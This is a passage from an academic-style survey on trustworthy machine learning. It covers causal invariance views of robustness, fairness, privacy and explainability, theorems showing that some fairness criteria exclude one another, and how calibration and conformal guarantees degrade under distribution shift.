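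Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use such graphs to explain why properties of trustworthy models conflict. They describe four of these properties as invariance requirements, which a model meets if its behaviour or performance stays stable under a stated set of changes.

| Property | What changes | What should stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The environment, such as the hospital | The loss, within a bound |
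| Fairness | The protected attribute | Predictions, either overall or among people with the same outcome |
| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | The result of training, approximately |
| Explainability | Irrelevant features of a case | The prediction, which should respond predictably to relevant features |

Accuracy on existing data conflicts with these goals because using any correlation can improve it. Demographic parity between age groups, for instance, prevents a readmission model from making full use of illnesses that become more common with age. Binkyte and colleagues think such conflicts are worse than they need to be because most methods suppress every statistical link with the protected attribute. They propose selective invariance, which blocks only the causal paths that people consider unacceptable. They accept that purely statistical methods may be enough for a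 single property under a limited set of changes, but argue that a developer who wants several properties together has to know which correlations reflect stable mechanisms.

The shared form is loose, however. Robustness requires stable loss and demographic parity requires stable predictions, and keeping one stable can mean changing the other. If a hospital starts phoning patients at home and fewer return, a model has to lower its scores to stay accurate. Explainability even includes a requirement that predictions change. Because so many requirements fit the definition, fitting it is weak evidence that these four goals belong together.

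### A simulated readmission model

Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the argument with 6,000 synthetic patients at three hospitals. Their causal graph has the following arrows:

- Age group, the protected attribute, influences lab results, insurance type and, slightly, readmission itself.
- Lab results influence readmission. The path from age through lab results counts as legitimate.
- Insurance type influences readmission. The path from age through insurance counts as unfair, as does the direct arrow from age.
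- The hospital influences readmission through its policies, which counts as legitimate.
- The hospital also produces an artifact in the data, such as a difference in imaging, which has no influence on readmission.

A patient returns if a weighted sum of these influences, plus noise, passes a threshold. Lab results and insurance type each have a weight of 1.5, and age has 0.2. The hospitals' policies add 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3. To test robustness, the researchers retrained each model without the third hospital's data and applied it to that hospital's patients. The artifact averages about 0 and 1.5 at the first two hospitals and 3 at the third, so a model that relies on it has to extrapolate.

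They compared five methods.

| Method | Inputs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Age, lab results, artifact, insurance | Fits an ordinary logistic regression |
| Privacy | Age, lab results, artifact, insurance | Adds random noise to every input |
| Fairness | Lab results, artifact, insurance | Penalises any difference in average prediction between age groups |
| Partial implicit causal | Lab results, artifact, insurance | Applies group DRO to the first two hospitals and four extra synthetic ones, and redraws each patient's insurance type as if the patient belonged to the other age group |
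| Explicit causal | Lab results, hospital | Uses the graph to choose the inputs |

The explicit causal model ranked first on fairness, privacy, explainability and accuracy. The partial implicit method had the best Brier score at the held-out hospital. The fairness penalty weakened the legitimate path through lab results as well as the unfair path, which lowered accuracy. It also made the model rely more on the artifact. Binkyte and colleagues rescaled all the scores so that higher is better and measured fairness relative to the worst method, so the rankings are more informative than the size of the differences between methods.

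Three of the explicit model's four wins follow from its design. The fairness score measures how much predictions change when insurance type changes, and this model does not use insurance type. Explainability is the share of variation in predictions that comes from lab results and the hospital, which are the model's only inputs. Binkyte and colleagues call that result trivial. The privacy test has an attacker guess the insurance type from the lab results and the prediction. In this simulation the hospital is unrelated to insurance, so an attacker who already has the lab results gains nothing from the model's prediction.

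The model's higher accuracy is more surprising, since it leaves out insurance type, a strong cause of readmission. But it was the only model given the hospital's identity, which the others had to infer from a noisy artifact. Binkyte and colleagues reply that a developer would know from the graph to include the hospital. Even so, a model given age, insurance, lab results and the hospital would do at least as well with enough data, so this result does not show that developers can block the unfair paths without losing accuracy.

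The fairness score can also miss part of the unfair effect. Lab values average 0.8 higher in one age group, so a model trained without age and insurance can give lab results extra weight as a stand-in for both. A test that changes only the insurance type won't detect this.

The partial implicit method succeeded at the third hospital, possibly because it was trained on data from four extra hospitals. A developer can learn from the graph that policy matters, but not that the third hospital's policy adds −0.3.

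Robustness and fairness also require different repairs in this example, and neither repair achieves the other's purpose. The graph helps a developer plan both. To make the model more robust, the developer would drop the artifact, which has nothing to do with age. Dropping age and insurance type would make the model fairer, but their effects on readmission are the same at every hospital, so robustness gives no reason to drop them. Fairness and privacy do improve together, because both scores depend on insurance type.

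### Whether selective invariance removes the cost

The best formal argument that fairness need not reduce accuracy comes from Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Suppose the training data are biased because group membership affects who gets into the dataset. They prove that, under certain causal graphs, the counterfactually fair model that is most accurate on the biased data is also the most accurate model of any kind in the unbiased population. In these cases, counterfactual fairness is a form of robustness to the shift from biased to unbiased data.

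A test of this used US census records with a simulated group and simulated bias. When selection into the data depended on the outcome, an ordinary model was more accurate than the fair model on the biased data (87.7% against 86.1%) but less accurate on the unbiased data (85.7% against 86.6%). When selection depended on the other features, the two models were equally accurate on the unbiased data.

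Their theory also helps choose among fairness criteria. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity when group membership distorts the recorded outcome, to equalized odds when selection depends on the outcome, and to a form of calibration when selection depends on the features. But this theorem assumes that group membership does not affect the actual outcome, so it does not apply to the readmission graph, where age affects readmission along three paths. Counterfactuals about race are also ambiguous. Anthis and Veitch ask whether a Black defendant, had he been White, would have grown up in the same neighbourhood with the same schooling.

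Where the protected attribute does affect the outcome, blocking its effects usually makes predictions less accurate. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate this loss of accuracy for each causal path. In their simplest example, two equally large groups differ in an outcome such as the cost of care, partly because group membership directly adds an amount α. A model that ignores the direct effect narrows the gap in average predictions by α and raises the mean squared error by α²/2. Adding a constant term to the model would halve that increase. On real datasets, they found that fairness and accuracy almost always conflicted. They think that when researchers report no trade-off, it is often because they study equalized odds or calibration, which an ideal predictor can satisfy.

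Selective invariance can also produce bad decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study a college that sees only applicants' race and test score, and wants to block the path by which race affects scores through unequal educational opportunity. Had their race been different, students with the score that gives the highest chance of admission would have had a range of other scores. Fairness requires their chance of admission to equal the average chance over that range. Since no score gives a higher chance than theirs, this is possible only if every score in the range gives the same chance. The college must therefore admit everyone with the same probability. The readmission model avoids this result because lab results are not on the blocked paths. More generally, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution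 of applicants, some other policy would serve both academic success and diversity better than one that satisfies this kind of fairness.

Binkyte and colleagues concede that some fairness conflicts are disputes about values. People may agree that a factor really causes an outcome and still think it wrong to use it in a decision. They say a causal graph can then show where the trade-off comes from, so that people can debate the choice openly, but cannot remove it. Their own example makes such a choice by treating lab results as legitimate and insurance as unfair. A critic could object that lab results partly reflect years of unequal care.

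### Causal features in new places

For robustness, the causal account predicts that models will transfer better if they rely on causes of the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, including hospital readmission. They used published research to select features that almost certainly influence the outcome, which for readmission left 5 of 46. Within the margins of error, models with all the features were at least as accurate as models with only the causal ones in every task, in both the original domain and the new one. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Invariant risk minimisation and four similar methods also did not outperform standard models trained on a broader set of possibly causal features.

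The causal features were approximations, and some real causes were surely missing from the data, but adding or removing single features did not change the overall result. Nastl and Hardt say their findings challenge the assumptions of causal theory rather than its validity. The theory guarantees that causal features give the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large changes to the features, and in their synthetic experiments causal features did best only when the shift was strong. Binkyte and colleagues' simulation has a strong shift, since the artifact's values at the third hospital lie far outside their usual range in training.

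Binkyte and colleagues discuss other objections. They cite a 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues that a model cannot recover the separate factors behind its data from observations without further assumptions. They reply that methods without an explicit graph offer no guarantees but can still soften trade-offs. In response to the objection that invariant risk minimisation fails with too few environments, they call for more varied benchmarks. They also admit that a wrong graph can lead a developer to enforce the wrong invariances. These replies narrow the claim from a general solution to a method that works when its assumptions hold.

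Another objection is that larger models and more data will improve performance anyway, and that causal methods are impractical at that scale. Binkyte and colleagues answer that causal guidance can be partial, for example through altered training examples or fine-tuning, and that it can reduce the amount of data needed. Their simulation cannot show whether this holds for large models, because it uses small models with at most four inputs.

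### Whether calibration fills the gap for uncertainty

Uncertainty estimation is not among the four properties, although the Brier score, which Binkyte and colleagues use to measure robustness, depends on the quality of predicted probabilities. The natural way to add uncertainty estimation is to require calibration in every environment, because Wu and colleagues proved this equivalent to invariance. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) had already proved a similar result, that a developer can make any invariant classifier calibrated in every training environment by remapping its scores, without raising its squared error in any of them. This part of uncertainty estimation therefore has the same form as robustness.

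Wald and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. For land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst new region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. For tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, it rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, but this gain is less certain because accuracy under ordinary training varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. These results do not show how well calibrated the models were in the new regions or hospital.

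Their guarantees for new environments cover only linear models with normally distributed features. For a classifier with ten unstable features, the proof needs at least 21 training environments. It also assumes that the environment does not directly influence the outcome. The readmission graph includes that direct influence, so a model calibrated at the first two hospitals could still be wrong at the third.

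Calibration within age groups also conflicts with selective invariance in that graph. Among patients with the same lab results at the same hospital, one age group returns more often because of its insurance and the direct effect of age. The explicit causal model gives both groups the same score, so that score is miscalibrated for at least one of them.

Epistemic uncertainty fits the causal account least well. A hospital that wants a warning about unfamiliar patients needs the model's confidence to fall, rather than stay the same, when the environment changes.

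## The case for treating them as separate problems

Binkyte and colleagues concede that some conflicts over fairness are disputes about values. This is a good starting point for the opposite view, that robustness, fairness and uncertainty estimation are separate problems. Few researchers defend this view outright, so most of the case for it comes from work with other purposes: critiques of how computer scientists define fairness, proofs that fairness criteria conflict, and research on reliability that leaves fairness out.

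### Measuring calibration and judging fairness

To check whether its readmission model is calibrated, a hospital can take the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, wait 30 days and count how many came back. People with opposite politics would get the same answer. To check whether the model is fair, the hospital must first decide questions that counting outcomes doesn't settle: which groups to compare, how bad a missed patient is compared with a needless phone call, and whether admission records fairly measure who needed care.

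Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) go further in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, arguing that fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as courts and employment, and that calling a model fair apart from its social context is a category error. One of their examples is the risk score that a US judge sees when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain thresholds. But judges do not consistently follow the recommendations, and if they depart from them more for some defendants than for others, the racial disparity in who is jailed may exceed that limit.

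The hospital's readmission model could likewise become less fair to Black patients without any change in the data or its predictions. Suppose an insurer buys the model and charges higher premiums to everyone it flags. If the patients and their outcomes stay the same, the model is exactly as accurate, robust and well calibrated as before. But its higher false-positive rate among Black patients, which used to bring them extra care, now raises their premiums.

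Selbst and colleagues also doubt that methods from robustness research can handle such cases. Domain adaptation represents a new context only as a shift in the joint distribution of features and outcomes, which they consider too limited to capture how social context differs between, for example, hiring and criminal justice. The insurer's case involves no shift, so none of the methods that Creager and colleagues compared would detect it.

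Some legal standards of fairness depend on reasons as well as results. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may not be. The four-fifths ratio, which computer scientists have turned into a fairness criterion, is only the first step in a legal inquiry. The employer can then argue that its hiring test is related to the job, and the worker can reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

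Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why more mathematics would not resolve disputes about fairness. They borrow a distinction from social science between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and its operationalization, the formula that stands in for it. Teaching ability is a construct, and a formula based on pupils' test scores is one operationalization of it. Evidence can help people choose a better formula if they agree on what it should capture, but with fairness they disagree about that. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "an essentially contested construct". In their view, debates about its definitions are really debates about values, and holding them in mathematical terms makes them harder to follow for the people the systems affect most.

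But researchers in the other two fields make value judgements too. A robustness researcher has to choose which changes a model should withstand and how much accuracy to give up for that. The invented hospital that switched to group DRO accepted 475 more errors in its large group to avoid 140 in its small one, and no experiment could show whether that was right. In uncertainty estimation, somebody has to choose the coverage level, such as 90%. Jacobs and Wallach find such choices even in measuring height. A designer who bases the height of a kitchen counter on people's standing height may make it useless to someone in a wheelchair.

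A less obvious choice in calibration is which outcome to predict. US health systems have used models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and many of these models predict future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on White patients with similar needs. Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. A model could predict costs with perfect calibration in every group and still understate the needs of Black patients, and comparing predicted and actual costs would not reveal the problem.

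In each field, people choose a standard and then check a model against it. Once a hospital has chosen equalized odds for Black and White patients, it can check a model by counting, just as it would to check calibration. Fairness still differs in kind from robustness and uncertainty estimation, though less than it first appears. Robustness and calibration standards are conditions on data and predictions, but a fairness standard can also depend on an employer's reasons or on what happens to the people a model flags, which no condition on data and predictions alone can express.

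### Why some fairness criteria exclude one another

The best-known clash between fairness criteria concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they are connected.

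Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no label performs in a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative or miss rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the label misses.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the label flags.

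In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the label catches pN(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision (PPV) and miss rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ unless both are zero. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

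| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of those) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags (one for every four correct) | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

Chouldechova also calculates how such a gap affects sentences under a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If those are 24 and 12 months, the 15-point gap in the table adds an average of 1.8 months for the group with the higher false-positive rate.

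In the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute, the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If precision and miss rates had been equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would have made the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. However, COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so part of the difference in base rates may reflect whom the police arrest rather than who commits crimes.

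Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, an equal average score in both groups among people with positive outcomes, and an equal average score among people with negative outcomes. A score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with positive outcomes and x that of everyone else, with both the same in each group. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

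(1 − p)x + py = p

For base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, this gives x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have other solutions, such as scoring everyone at the base rate. The theorem applies to any way of producing scores, including a nurse's own estimates. In an approximate version of the theorem, nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

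Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked in *On Fairness and Calibration* how much of equalized odds a calibrated score can keep. They proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect calibrated score can equalise only one measure of error, such as the average score among people with negative outcomes or a single weighted mix of the two kinds of error. If the predictions for the worse-served group cannot be improved, equalising even that one measure requires worsening the predictions for the other group. Their method does this by replacing a random share of the better-served group's scores with that group's base rate.

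Suppose that in group A, with a base rate of 0.5, people with negative outcomes receive an average score of 0.125. In group B, with a base rate of 0.2, they receive 0.05. The method equalises these averages by replacing the scores of a random half of group B with the group's base rate, 0.2. The scores remain calibrated, and the average among people in B with negative outcomes rises to 0.125. But the average among those with positive outcomes falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while in A it stays at 0.875. The gap between the groups in this second kind of error, low scores for people with positive outcomes, grows from 0.075 to 0.375.

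Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. For heart disease, middle-aged and older adults had similar error costs from the start, so little had to change. For income, the method equalised false negatives between men and women but widened the gap in false positives. For COMPAS, it could not equalise false positives, because even giving every White defendant the base rate would not have made their predictions bad enough to match those for Black defendants. They suggest that it may be best to pursue only one of the two goals. For COMPAS, they think it would be most useful to improve predictions for Black defendants with more data or more informative features.

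Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive the main conflicts from one framework. They show that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of three notions of fairness.

| Pair of requirements | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Same distribution of scores in each group, and same distribution among people with the same outcome | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
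| Same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, and same outcome rate at each score | Only perfect scores |
| Same distribution of scores in each group, and same outcome rate at each score | None |

They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. If the data for two groups differ in any way, some further criterion will detect the difference, even if the base rates are equal. For example, two groups of patients may have the same average blood pressure but a different spread, and if the spread is also the same, a finer comparison may still reveal a difference. Under the theorem, every difference between groups counts as possible unfairness, including differences in age or illness that few people would object to. The result is a good reason not to trust a checklist, but it does not show that any particular model treats people unjustly.

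### How far the conflicts reach

The size of these conflicts depends on how much the base rates differ. In Maryland, 11.1% of White and 12.8% of Black patients returned. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, a false-positive rate of 11% for White patients would mean a rate of about 13% for Black patients. A hospital that tolerated a two-point gap could meet all three criteria. LACE's actual false-positive rate for Black patients was 16%, so the difference in base rates explains less than half of the gap between the groups. Most of the rest arises because LACE flagged a larger share of the Black patients who returned.

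*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study that reached a similar conclusion using 18 real datasets. When the researchers allowed small disparities, they found many models that approximately satisfied criteria known to be incompatible in theory.

Decisions also leave more room for compromise than scores do. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the exact condition under which a set of yes-or-no decisions could have come from applying a single cutoff to calibrated scores. In each group, the share of positive outcomes among flagged people must be at least the cutoff, and the share of negative outcomes among those not flagged must exceed one minus the cutoff.

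Suppose a rule flags 80% of people with positive outcomes and 10% of the rest in both groups, where the base rates are again 0.5 and 0.2. Of the people it flags, 89% in the first group and 67% in the second have positive outcomes. Of the people it does not flag, 18% in the first group and 5% in the second have positive outcomes. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated within both groups, and a cutoff of 50% reproduces the rule's decisions, with equal error rates. This is consistent with the theorems because a flag means a higher risk in the first group than in the second, and the average scores among people with the same outcome also differ between the groups. The hospital also needs a rule that works equally well for both groups, which may mean making it worse for one of them.

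A bigger weakness of using incompatibility to justify separating the three fields is that it would also justify splitting up fairness, whose own criteria conflict with each other. Calibration within groups is a criterion for both fairness and good uncertainty estimates, so its conflict with equal error rates divides fairness researchers as much as it divides the fields. The first conflict in Smola and Smola's table is between demographic parity and equal error rates, and doesn't involve calibration.

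The same conflicts arise within robustness research. The proofs work for any two groups, so they also apply to two hospitals with different readmission rates, such as Vanderbilt (15.1%) and Dartmouth (10.2%). An imperfect score cannot be calibrated at both hospitals and also have matching averages across them, both for patients who return and for those who do not. Invariant risk minimisation and conditionally invariant representations, two of the robustness methods that Creager and colleagues compare, have these conflicting aims. The checklist theorem also implies that a hospital cannot prove its new patients resemble its old ones by comparing a fixed list of statistics. Fairness and robustness therefore share a structure, which if anything favours treating them as one agenda.

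According to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, ordinary training, which only minimises average loss, tends to favour calibration within groups over other fairness criteria, even when the developer ignores fairness. Accuracy, good probabilities and this kind of fairness therefore tend to go together, but equal error rates may require a different approach. Researchers have also measured this tension in X-ray models.

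### Reliability research without fairness

A research programme that combines robustness with uncertainty estimation and leaves out fairness avoids much of this trouble. It aims to make predictions that people can safely rely on, and its two parts support each other. No model can stay accurate under every change in the data, but good uncertainty estimates can help it withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong.

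Research on machine learning safety often treats robustness, fairness and uncertainty estimation separately. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists four problems, and fairness is not among them. The first is robustness to attackers and to rare, extreme events. The second is monitoring, which includes detecting unfamiliar inputs and calibrating predictions. The other two are alignment, which means making models pursue the goals people intend, and systemic safety, which concerns risks from the wider setting in which people use models.

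*Plex* (2022) defines reliability by performance in three areas: uncertainty, robust generalization, and adaptation to new data. It extended two large pretrained models, one for images and one for text, and tested them on ten types of tasks using 40 datasets. The models set new records on many of the datasets without tuning for individual tasks, and the previous records were usually set by models specialised for the task. This is good evidence that one model can do well on both robustness and uncertainty. Scale could explain part of the result, since the models had up to a billion parameters and were trained on up to four billion examples.

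Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, develops selective prediction along similar lines, using copies of a neural network saved at several points during training. If the copies' predictions for a case disagree, the method gives no answer. This avoids training several networks separately, and Rabanser tests the method on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs too. Rabanser also identifies five sources of error that keep selective prediction from the ideal, in which a model always rejects its wrong answers first. One is poor ranking of cases by confidence, which calibration alone cannot fix. For example, lowering every confidence score without changing the order of the scores leaves the model rejecting the same cases first.

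Philosophers have also treated reliability as a subject in its own right. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan bring together work on why models that are accurate in training can fail in real use, and place the subject within epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. On this view, robustness and uncertainty estimation share the goal of establishing when someone is justified in relying on a prediction. Fairness falls outside that goal because it concerns how to treat people, and a well-justified prediction can still be the wrong basis for a decision about them.

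Some experimental evidence supports treating fairness as a separate problem. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, studied models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. The study gave each participant four separate scores for its contribution to the joint model's accuracy, demographic parity, tolerance of random noise and resistance to adversarial attack. Most of the scores approximated the Shapley value, the average improvement when a participant joins, taken over every possible joining order. Across images, film reviews and census data, the four scores were largely uncorrelated. A hospital whose records made a shared model more accurate might therefore leave its fairness unchanged or even reduce it.

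However, these results do not support grouping robustness with uncertainty in particular. Tolerance of noise and resistance to attack, both forms of robustness, were as unrelated to each other as to fairness. Pejo did not measure uncertainty or performance on data from a new source. The image dataset, CIFAR-10, contains only animals and vehicles, so its "sensitive group" cannot have been a group of people. Each experiment also had only 4 or 20 participants, which makes a moderate correlation hard to detect.

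A coherent programme that leaves out fairness is also weaker evidence than it seems that fairness doesn't belong, because researchers have built one that leaves out uncertainty too. Group DRO serves both robustness and fairness, and most of the surveys that pair those two have no heading for uncertainty. The same reasoning would exclude uncertainty instead. The fact that two of the properties fit together is little evidence about whether the third belongs with them.

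Questions of fairness also tend to return once people use reliable models to make decisions. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high. A bank could do this to avoid lending to certain applicants without formally rejecting them. Rabanser's proposed defence includes a calibration audit, and another part of the work relates ranking errors to multicalibration. So a research programme that leaves fairness out of its goals may still need tools that fairness researchers developed.

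### Whether "trustworthy" names one property

If reliability research is coherent without fairness, "trustworthy" may just be a label for reliability plus several other things. Some philosophers object to the label. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, argued in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy. His argument fits a common distinction in philosophy between trust and reliance. A bridge can fail the people who rely on it, but it cannot betray them. On that view a model can at most be reliable, and the duty to be fair falls on whoever uses it, such as a hospital. Selbst and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fairness by a different argument.

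Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, calls trustworthiness "even more tricky" than robustness and avoids defining it. Hornischer assumes only that a trustworthy system must be robust, which is enough to show that any limit on robustness also limits trustworthiness. Hornischer also notes that the European experts require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. An engineer can test for robustness, but a system that passes could still be unlawful or unethical.

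Hornischer's assumption suggests a modest defence of the term "trustworthy" by analogy with "roadworthy". A car is roadworthy if its brakes, lights and tyres all pass inspection. Brakes and lights have little in common mechanically, and mechanics don't need a theory that unites them, but the word is still useful because a fault in any of these parts is a reason to keep the car off the road. Similarly, a hospital could reject a readmission model because it fails on new patients, discriminates or gives misleading probabilities.

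Jacobs and Wallach's advice on contested constructs applies to this use of "trustworthy". They think people can measure something without agreeing on what it means, as long as they state which meaning they are using. A company that called its model trustworthy would have to say which tests the model had passed and why those tests were the right ones.

Anyone who makes this defence gives up the idea that trustworthiness is a single property. They also still have to decide what belongs on the list, since the case for including privacy and explainability is as good as the case for fairness. Governments decide what a car inspection covers, and the European experts tried to do something similar for AI with their seven requirements.

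## Whether uncertainty estimates hold when the data change

Robustness and uncertainty estimation are the two properties researchers most often study together. The reliability programmes combine them so that a model can withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. This works only if the uncertainty estimates stay reliable when the data change in ways that make the predictions worse.

### Why a calibrated model becomes overconfident

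A model's calibration depends on the data it is applied to. Suppose an image classifier has an average confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time on photographs like those in its training data. On blurred photographs it is right only 60% of the time. Its confidence will probably fall too, but not necessarily by the same amount, because training did not fit its confidence to its accuracy on blurred photographs. If average confidence drops to 80%, the classifier is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

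Risk scores have the same problem. A smaller share of patients returned at Dartmouth than at Vanderbilt, so a model calibrated at Vanderbilt that gave Dartmouth's patients the same average risk would overstate their risk by about five percentage points.

Temperature scaling, the most common correction, cannot correct for a change in the data. A neural network computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number T before the conversion. The developer chooses T to fit held-out cases from the training source, so T contains no information about the new data. If there are two possible answers and their scores differ by 3, the network gives the higher one a probability of 95%. With T = 1.5, the difference shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does too. *Beyond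 Accuracy* (2026) reports that a pretrained satellite-image model, tested on images corrupted by cloud, had an expected calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

### What large comparisons found

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty. They trained networks on images, newsgroup posts and records of clicks on online advertisements, then tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and replaced some of the categories in the advertising data with random ones. The methods included dropout, which averages predictions while randomly switching off parts of a network, and deep ensembles, which average several networks trained from different random starting points.

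The table shows the median calibration error across the altered test sets. A quarter of those sets had an error at least as high as the figure in brackets.

| | CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | Criteo (advertisement clicks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.097 (0.135) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.113 (0.149) |
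| Dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.085 (0.116) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Uncertainty estimates got worse under every method as the data shifted further, and good calibration on the original test data did not usually mean good calibration on shifted data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the estimates worse overall. Ensembles were the most robust by most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Networks that make similar predictions on familiar cases can make different ones on altered cases, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers confidence. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect.

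Ensembles reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 57.5% under the most severe distortions, and its calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.206.

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes in data that occur when models are used. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new scanners, laboratories and countries. Ensembles of three models were again better calibrated than single models. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than network size.

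Some recent pretrained models become better calibrated under shift, partly because they start out underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent image models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which cancelled some of this underconfidence. On a newly collected version of the test set, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for three older ones. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand, for example by temperature scaling, can remove the advantage. Under the strongest distortions, this correction increased calibration error by 0.034 for EVA, one of the recent models. The advantage also disappeared in a medical test, where all the models' calibration worsened as distortions of skin images made them less accurate.

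Bayesian methods have a clearer benefit. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, compared nine such methods, counting ensembles among them. They trained networks to recognise sleep stages in electrical recordings from mice, then tested them on five groups of animals that differed from the training animals in genotype, laboratory or species. For one type of network, an ensemble of ten raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 76.0% to 82.1% on the new groups. It also cut the Brier score from 24.2% to 16.2%, while temperature scaling cut it only to 23.9%. On animals like those in training, the ensemble raised F1 by just two percentage points.

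Sørensen and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that a more exact Bayesian approximation need not be more robust to covariate shift. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that on one of two tabular datasets, a single model was better calibrated than an ensemble before and after the data shifted.

### Where the conformal guarantee breaks

The proof of the conformal guarantee shows where it needs old and new patients to be exchangeable. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has scored 99 past patients, so that the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The proof then takes three steps:

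1. Rank the score of a new patient's true outcome together with the 99 old scores.
2. If old and new patients are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties).
3. The set contains the true outcome if the new score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90/100.

Only step 2 assumes anything about the data. If the model makes larger errors at a new hospital, the new score is more likely to rank in the top ten, so coverage falls below 90%.

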